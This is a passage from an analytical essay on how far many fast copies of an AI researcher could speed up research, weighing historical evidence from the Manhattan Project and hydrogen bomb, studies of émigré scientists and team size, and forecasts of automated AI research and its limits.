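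Stars can also keep others out of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more papers on average in the star's field. These extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". Heisenberg's prestige similarly protected his mistake about the stability of reactors. The two studies of deaths measure different groups of people, so their percentages can't simply be subtracted.

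The opposite event, the arrival of outstanding scientists, had a larger effect. Moser and colleagues studied chemists who fled to the United States from German and Austrian universities. They could not study physicists this way because the émigrés on the Manhattan Project did secret work that they rarely patented. They divided American chemical patents from 1920 to 1970 into 166 fields in which German-speaking professors had been active. At least one émigré held a patent in 60 of these fields, and the other 106 served as the comparison.

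*German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) estimates that after 1933 American inventors patented 31 per cent more in the émigrés' fields than the comparison fields would suggest. Only 26 émigré professors were professionally active in the United States. The estimate could be too high if the émigrés had moved into fields that were already growing, or too low because antisemitism kept some of them out of the most promising fields. For example, DuPont, which later built Hanford, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

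To deal with this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, wherever they went afterwards. Those fields could not reflect American opportunities or prejudices. The second estimate was 71 per cent, so the first was probably too low. Both estimates depend on how well the comparison fields show what would have happened otherwise, and they fell most when the researchers allowed for each field's own earlier trend.

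Most of the gain came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, and most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. American inventors already in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' own co-inventors became active mainly after 1940 and continued through the 1950s. Because this process is slow, a three-year crash programme can recruit people who already have the right training but ends before most of the students and imitators of its leading scientists can contribute.

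A field can produce more patents without speeding up work on a particular result by as much. If a result in one of these fields needed a fixed amount of work, and every patent brought it equally closer, 31 per cent more patents a year would cut a twelve-year wait to just over nine years. But patents rarely add up to a single result like this, because some repeat each other and others improve on something that already works. The saving would be smaller still if some of the work had to be done in sequence.

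More talent can also crowd a field. Moser and colleagues cite research by Borjas and Doran on a later migration of Soviet mathematicians to the United States. American mathematicians already in the same fields published less after the newcomers arrived, possibly because both groups competed for journal space and other resources that could not grow quickly. The American chemists had more room to expand.

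### Large teams and new ideas

The studies of émigrés and deaths concern the quality of scientists, but the cases also raise the question of how many should work together. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to find out whether each replaced earlier work or built on it (*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, 2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019).

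They used an index based on later citations. Suppose *F* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *B* cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*), which runs from −1 to 1. If *F* is 30, *B* is 10 and *R* is 60, the score is 0.2. A high score means that later scientists treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing the work behind it.

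As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Lone authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Part of the difference arises because large and small teams do different kinds of science. But nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' papers across teams of different sizes and controlled for each paper's subject.

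In October 2026, Huang and Xie challenged this result in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of about 60 million papers. They point out that larger teams cite more references. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite the paper together with one of its references, which raises *B* and lowers the score. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers. Larger teams then came out as more disruptive. Deleting references changes more than the length of the list, so they do not treat this test as proof of cause and effect.

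They also designed an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It identifies Nobel prize-winning papers much better than the old index does. The prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same fields and decades.

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the original study, and two colleagues replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a 1995 paper that extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium. The old index gives it −0.55, which fits a paper that built on earlier work, but the new index gives it +0.61. Lin, Yang and Wu show that a reference cannot produce a negative score on the new index if it has fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself. Long reference lists contain many such little-cited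 works, which raises the average and favours large teams.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write papers in the lowest 5 per cent for disruption, meaning those that built most strongly on earlier work. This supports an earlier reply to critics, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), which also reported that the effect of team size remained after controlling for the number of references.

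The reply makes a good case against the new index but does not settle the argument. Lin and colleagues do not explain why deleting references reverses the trend on their own index. Large teams could also be more common at both ends of the scale, as Nobel prize-winning papers are, and a count of only the lowest 5 per cent would not show this. The claim that small teams produce more new directions remains plausible but disputed, while the claim that large teams are good at developing existing ideas is better supported.

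The history of the bombs fits the original study quite well. Two people wrote the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and two wrote the report that led to the Mike test, and in each case a large organisation then developed the idea. Wu and colleagues describe the same sequence in their data, where large teams succeeded by building on the successful work of small ones. But the bombs cannot settle the dispute, because governments formed the large teams only after the small ones had found something to develop. The index also doesn't measure how long a team took, so a paper that opens up a new field may have taken one year or twenty.

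### Ideas that become harder to find

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, come closer to measuring speed. They define research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by its number of researchers. In their best-known example, manufacturers doubled the number of components on a computer chip about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine.

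The 18-fold increase in researchers may still have sped up progress, which would presumably have slowed without the extra people as the remaining problems became harder. Measuring their contribution would require comparing large and small groups working on the same problems at the same time. Over fifty years, both the number of researchers and the difficulty of the work changed, and the trend alone does not separate their effects.

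Building an atomic bomb became easier in one respect after 1945, because each new country could learn from earlier programmes. A country building its first bomb is trying to match what others have already done, whereas chip designers have to improve on their own best result every two years. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is therefore a better guide to fields such as fusion research, where physicists must keep improving on earlier machines, than to later bomb programmes.

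## What follows for many copies of one exceptional mind

A company with one excellent AI researcher can get more research by running more copies of it, running each copy faster, or training a better model and copying that instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller minds working together, a speed superintelligence as one that does what a person can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that does intellectual work people cannot manage in practice.

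Faster thinking and more minds speed up work in different ways. In the guide's example, a person thinking ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner. A fast mind can match a group by doing the parts of a task one after another, but a group cannot speed up steps that must be done in order. However, people in a group know different things and approach problems differently, an advantage that copies of one mind mostly lack.

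In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, which has the same title as his later book, Bostrom called human brain power "arguably" the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. The search for a hydrogen bomb design fits this claim well, but Hanford does not, because the scientists there were waiting for a reactor.

### More copies

Economists often use a simple rule for the effect of adding researchers: *N* times as many researchers give *N*^λ times the rate of progress. The number λ (lambda) is the parallelisation exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed, and if it is 0, extra researchers add nothing. Values in between give these speed-ups:

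| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 50 times | 3.2 | 4.8 | 19 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 16 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 | 251 | 31,600 |

At λ = 0.4, fifty times as many researchers make progress about five times as fast, and each further doubling of speed takes almost six times as many researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the value that Bloom and colleagues assumed. At that value, a hundred times the effort gives about thirty times the speed. Economists find λ hard to measure because the number of researchers and the difficulty of their problems have usually grown together.

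The exponent λ is below 1 partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent loss instead occurs because the most able people tend to go into research first, so a growing profession takes in less able members. Copies of an excellent researcher would all be equally able, which should bring λ closer to 1. But copies that think alike probably duplicate each other's work more often than people do. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

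The rule also gives absurd answers if *N* is large enough. At λ = 0.4, it implies that a million times as many scientists would have cut the Manhattan Project's 34 months to about four days. The rule is meant for the progress of a whole field after a moderate change in the number of scientists, and it doesn't account for a reactor taking nineteen months to build.

### Faster copies

Suppose thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and the copies think *k* times as fast as people. The project then speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*), a formula computer engineers call Amdahl's law. However large *k* becomes, this factor stays below 1/(1 − *f*), so a project that spends half its time on thinking can never go more than twice as fast through faster thinking alone.

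The atomic bomb illustrates how building time limits the gain from faster thinking, though the figures here are not an estimate. Ord puts the time from the discovery of fission to a working bomb at six and a half years, or 78 months. Full-scale work began after 42 of those months. If faster thinking had cut the 42 months to 3 and building had still taken 36, the total would have been 39 months, a twofold speed-up. If the thinking had taken no time at all, the speed-up would have been only about 2.2.

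The assumption about the first 42 months is generous, because fast thinkers would have found the fast-neutron bomb sooner but would still have had to wait for Roosevelt's decisions and Seaborg's cyclotron. The assumption about the last 36 months is slightly too strict, because Los Alamos spent some of them working out implosion.

The speed-up could be larger when research is held up by a missing idea. By August 1945 the United States had fission bombs that might start a hydrogen bomb. It took another 67 months to find a workable design and 20 more to test it. If fast thinking had cut the 67 months to 3, the design and test would have taken 23 months instead of 87, a speed-up of about 3.8 times.

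Bethe would have objected that the fission bombs of the 1940s were not good enough, a serious objection because improving them took tests as well as theory. But fast minds could have worked around another obstacle, the lack of computers. Von Neumann estimated that a full calculation of the Super would take people four years by hand. The same people thinking and writing fifty times as fast would have needed about a month. They would have learned much sooner that the design was wrong, and physicists in both countries found the right idea soon after giving up the wrong one.

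A developer can run fewer copies of an AI so that each one works faster. In the Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that a company could speed up its AI researchers from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by reducing their number to a million. This would usually be worthwhile for work with a long series of steps that must be done in order.

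### Better copies

The value of a better mind is harder to quantify. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, estimates it by converting gains in ability into an equivalent increase in the number of researchers. Suppose that making every researcher somewhat more capable helps as much as tripling their number, and that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Five such steps in ability would then make progress 7.6 times as fast, the same as having 243 times as many researchers of the original ability.

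Davidson's conversion of one von Neumann into 243 average physicists assumes only that each step in ability keeps helping by the same proportion, which he accepts is very uncertain. He doesn't believe the 243 could actually replace von Neumann. The figure could easily be too low. A mind that had read and understood everything might find it easy to solve some problems that nobody else could, and data on ordinary researchers wouldn't show this.

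More people have not historically brought proportionally more genius. A commenter on the *Superintelligence* reading guide pointed out that Europe in 1700 had Newton, despite having under 200 million people and far fewer scientists than today. By the commenter's count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter attributed this to how science is organised, arguing that a field can pay attention to only so many discoveries at once.

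Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments with it needed little more than a few wires and won a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable paper required an elaborate stack of nearly perfect layers. Both explanations fit the falling count. Better organisation might help a large team of AI copies a great deal if the first is right, but much less if the second is.

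### The case for a large speed-up

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question through three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total amount of computing power for their experiments, but their staff differ:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Mixed | All close to the best |

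In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. They ask readers to begin with SlowCorp, which has enormous computers but only a small, mediocre staff and one week to work. Most people would expect it to achieve very little. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that it could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI copies that each work fifty times as fast as a person.

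The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up research at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster has to explain why losing so much labour would hurt a company badly while gaining so much would hardly help it.

One possible explanation is that extra workers bring diminishing returns. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the increase in staff ten times as large as the decrease. Five times the workers at λ = 0.7 and fifty times at λ = 0.3 both give a factor of about three. Another possible explanation is that companies already balance spending on staff against spending on computers. A wheat farmer who lost nearly all the water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water would add little. Greenblatt doubts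 that this matters much, because AI research has kept going while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in twelve years.

He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and have only median researchers. To them, an AI company staffed by humans would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster and better workers would hardly help, and people might be making the same mistake about AI.

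The weak point is that the aliens would have had time to adapt. A real company suddenly reduced to SlowCorp's staff would do badly partly because its methods were designed for a larger staff. If it had always had few people and huge computers, it would have automated more of its experiments and shortened its training runs, and the gap would be smaller. This makes the tenfold estimate for the first step less secure, along with the estimate for the second step, which depends on it.

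If research were nothing but labour, fifty times the speed and a factor of three for the extra workers would multiply to a speed-up of about 160, so the guess of twenty already includes a large reduction. Even so, by Amdahl's law, a speed-up of twenty is possible only if less than 5 per cent of the present time is spent on waiting that the copies cannot shorten. Greenblatt must therefore expect the copies to get much more out of each experiment or to need far fewer experiments.

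Aschenbrenner imagines 100 million copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford, and expects them to make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year. This tenfold speed-up would come from about a million times as much research effort, which is equivalent to a λ of only 0.17. He keeps the estimate this low because the copies would have no more computers for their experiments than people had.

His colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and choosing only informative experiments could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computing on most projects. He also describes a senior researcher who could usually predict the results of an intern's proposed experiments without running them. Copies that had studied every past experiment might predict results even better.

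Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument. Tens of thousands of academics do research on machine learning, yet they contribute rather little to progress at the leading companies. One likely reason is that academics lack the companies' computers. If so, the example supports Bradbury, because 100 million copies sharing one company's computers would each have very little computing power.

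Aschenbrenner compares the step from human-level AI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb seven years later. The comparison illustrates how much more powerful superintelligence might be, but it gives less reason to expect fast progress, since Los Alamos spent most of those seven years on a design that did not work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model progress in technology as a whole, not just AI research. In their model, technology improves at a rate proportional to *S*^λ × *A*^−β, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent β, which they put at 2.4, reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much effort at first. To keep up that pace for ten years, effort must grow about 600-fold by the end.

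MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than the 21.5-fold increase in thinking needed for tenfold progress. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches that of all human researchers, enough for three centuries of progress at the present rate. They also allow for laboratories and physical work by giving thinking a weight of 70 per cent. If everything physical stays fixed, tenfold progress then takes about 80 times as much thinking.

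Their formula assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which did not happen at Hanford. In a footnote, they test a more pessimistic formula, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that on this assumption the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

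Better AI software gives a company better or cheaper AI researchers, a feedback loop that bomb research lacked. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this loop would outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. It would if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the software's performance. They conclude from past data that this is likely. Between 2012 and 2017, for instance, the computing needed to run image recognition at a fixed standard fell by a factor of 18.

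They consider two main obstacles: a fixed stock of computers limits the number of experiments, and training each new model can take months. They answer that better algorithms let experiments and training runs use less computing power and finish sooner. This has been true so far, but their data come from years when companies were also adding computers rapidly, so the data are weaker evidence about a period in which only the software improves.

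### A ceiling on parallel research

Most of these models assume that more researchers always help, even if each adds less than the one before. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper's example is an imagined factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

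He proposes that useful research effort depends on how many researchers there are and how well people can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Whichever is scarcer sets the limit. He calls the means of dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. The coloured cards at Los Alamos, which let several calculations share the same machines, would be a simple early example.

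A field can then use only so many researchers at any moment, though better tools can raise that ceiling. Trammell sees three possible outcomes once AI has automated research. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as the usual models predict. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, research may settle at a higher growth rate without accelerating further.

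Adding more copies can speed up AI research only so much, for two reasons. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten any of them. The researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They could not avoid these limits by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be far too many possible models to store, let alone test.

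This argument weakens some forecasts more than others. Greenblatt and Lifland get only a factor of three from fifty times the workers, so even if the extra workers added nothing, AutomatedCorp's workers would still think fifty times as fast as NormalCorp's. The threat to their estimate is instead the time that training runs take. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast and Eth and Davidson's depend more on the amount of research effort, so a low ceiling would weaken them more.

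Trammell does not conclude that an explosion is unlikely. He grants that each copy could become more intelligent, and that going from people to AI could raise the ceiling a lot in one step. He also thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually slowed technology more than the difficulty of using them together has. The atomic bomb may have been an exception, because the speed of its development depended so much on factories.

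Nobody knows the limit on how much adding copies can speed up research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. At some size, the added agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast the limit can rise.

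*When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether automated AI research would accelerate or level off. Even good data might not end the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same new evidence differently.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects very rapid progress from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he also lists five things that limit how much intelligence can achieve. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on his argument, lets users raise the level of intelligence and see how far each field speeds up. The history of nuclear research has an example of each limit:

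| Amodei's limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Experiments and processes take real time | Uranium had to spend weeks in Hanford's reactor before it held enough plutonium |
| Some problems need data that nobody has yet | Los Alamos could not measure reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some |
| Some systems are too complex to predict | Plasma leaked from Princeton's stellarator, and for years nobody knew why |
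| People may resist, or must take part | Bush needed Roosevelt's approval |
| Physical laws set hard limits | An aircraft reactor needed a shield almost too heavy to fly |

More copies would have helped somewhat with the second and third of these, by getting more out of the data that existed, but could have done very little about the time in the reactor. Levin and Maas similarly argue that if an AI system has to learn by acting in the physical world in real time, that training limits how much time a richer project can save.

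MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest far more carefully. This is a reasonable answer for technology as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular result, such as a drug or a power plant, from one of the slow fields.

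Tasks that only people can do similarly limit how much copies can speed up research. If AI instantly does 70 per cent of the work in a project, the remaining 30 per cent means the project can go at most 3.3 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that while some tasks still need people, cheaper and more numerous copies can speed up research only to a ceiling. More capable AI raises that ceiling by taking over more tasks, but research reaches it only as the number of copies grows.

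Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI speeds up research in a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. The effect therefore differs widely between fields. It would also have differed widely between the two halves of the Manhattan Project, because thinking was a large share of the work at Los Alamos and a small share at Oak Ridge.

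Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on what happens after a discovery. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may well find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients.

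They do not treat such delays as fixed, and think the next step is to ask how to shorten them, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators. Groves took a similar approach when he faced steps that seemed to need years, and he shortened the schedule by skipping the pilot plants. A drug regulator would have to be more careful, since an undetected fault could harm patients rather than just shut down a factory.

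Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is ready to do research on its own. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical results of 2026 all came from tasks with answers that are easy to check. Someone who expects large speed-ups can answer that models improve within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better ones. But AutomatedCorp's 200,000 excellent researchers remain an assumption until the results change.

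### How copies would differ from the scientists of Los Alamos

Copies need no training if the original has already been trained. Los Alamos had to recruit people who were already trained, but Aschenbrenner points out that a company could teach one AI researcher about its work and then copy that researcher. The copies would also stay with the company, whereas most of the theorists left Los Alamos after the war.

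Copies should also be easier to coordinate. They can start with the same knowledge of a project and exchange code and experimental records directly. The Soviet programme lost an idea when secrecy kept Fuchs's 1948 report from Sakharov, a kind of loss that copies with shared files can avoid. But good files are not enough, as Anthropic found when its agents lost track of their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

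The most serious disadvantage is that copies share their errors. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the similarity of today's copies "a severe limitation".

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one mind in ten is able to see a missing idea at all, and that a researcher with such a mind has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a year. Any single researcher then has a 1 per cent chance. Teams of a hundred do very differently, depending on who is in them:

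| Team of 100 | Chance of finding the idea in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 different minds | 63% |
| 10 different minds, with 10 copies of each | 49% |
| 100 copies of one mind | 10% |

A million copies of one mind would still have only a 10 per cent chance of finding the idea, because nine times out of ten none of them could see it. On work that every copy can do, such as preparing calculations, a hundred copies would be as good as a hundred different people. A little variety could remedy much of the shared blind spot, since ten kinds of mind would provide most of the benefit of a hundred.

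Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have already solved this problem. That is a large assumption for an argument about 200,000 copies, but a smaller one if most of the gain comes from speed. A fast mind can try many approaches in turn, though only those that occur to it.

Los Alamos also had people who sincerely disagreed with each other, as Bethe and Teller did. A company can tell one copy to criticise another, and this should catch slips and bad calculations, because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. The critic would have no career to protect and no reason to defer to an eminent scientist like Heisenberg. But it would probably accept any assumption it shared with the copy it was criticising.

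Training may give every copy some of the same assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible "abstraction barrier" in which AI that learns mainly from what people have written may be unable to get beyond the concepts people already use. The training data for a model trained on the physics of 1935 would have included many papers that misinterpreted Fermi's experiments, along with Ida Noddack's neglected suggestion of the right answer. It is hard to guess whether the model would have given her suggestion much weight, but a company with a thousand copies could at least have assigned one to work on it.

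Developers may be able to make copies less alike. Trammell expects that they could eventually train teams of AI researchers to differ more than people do, because an artificial network is much easier to alter than a brain. Developers could also combine models from several companies, although models that learned from much the same text may have similar blind spots. But copies with different training would need more effort to understand each other and could no longer pass on everything they had learned by sharing a file.
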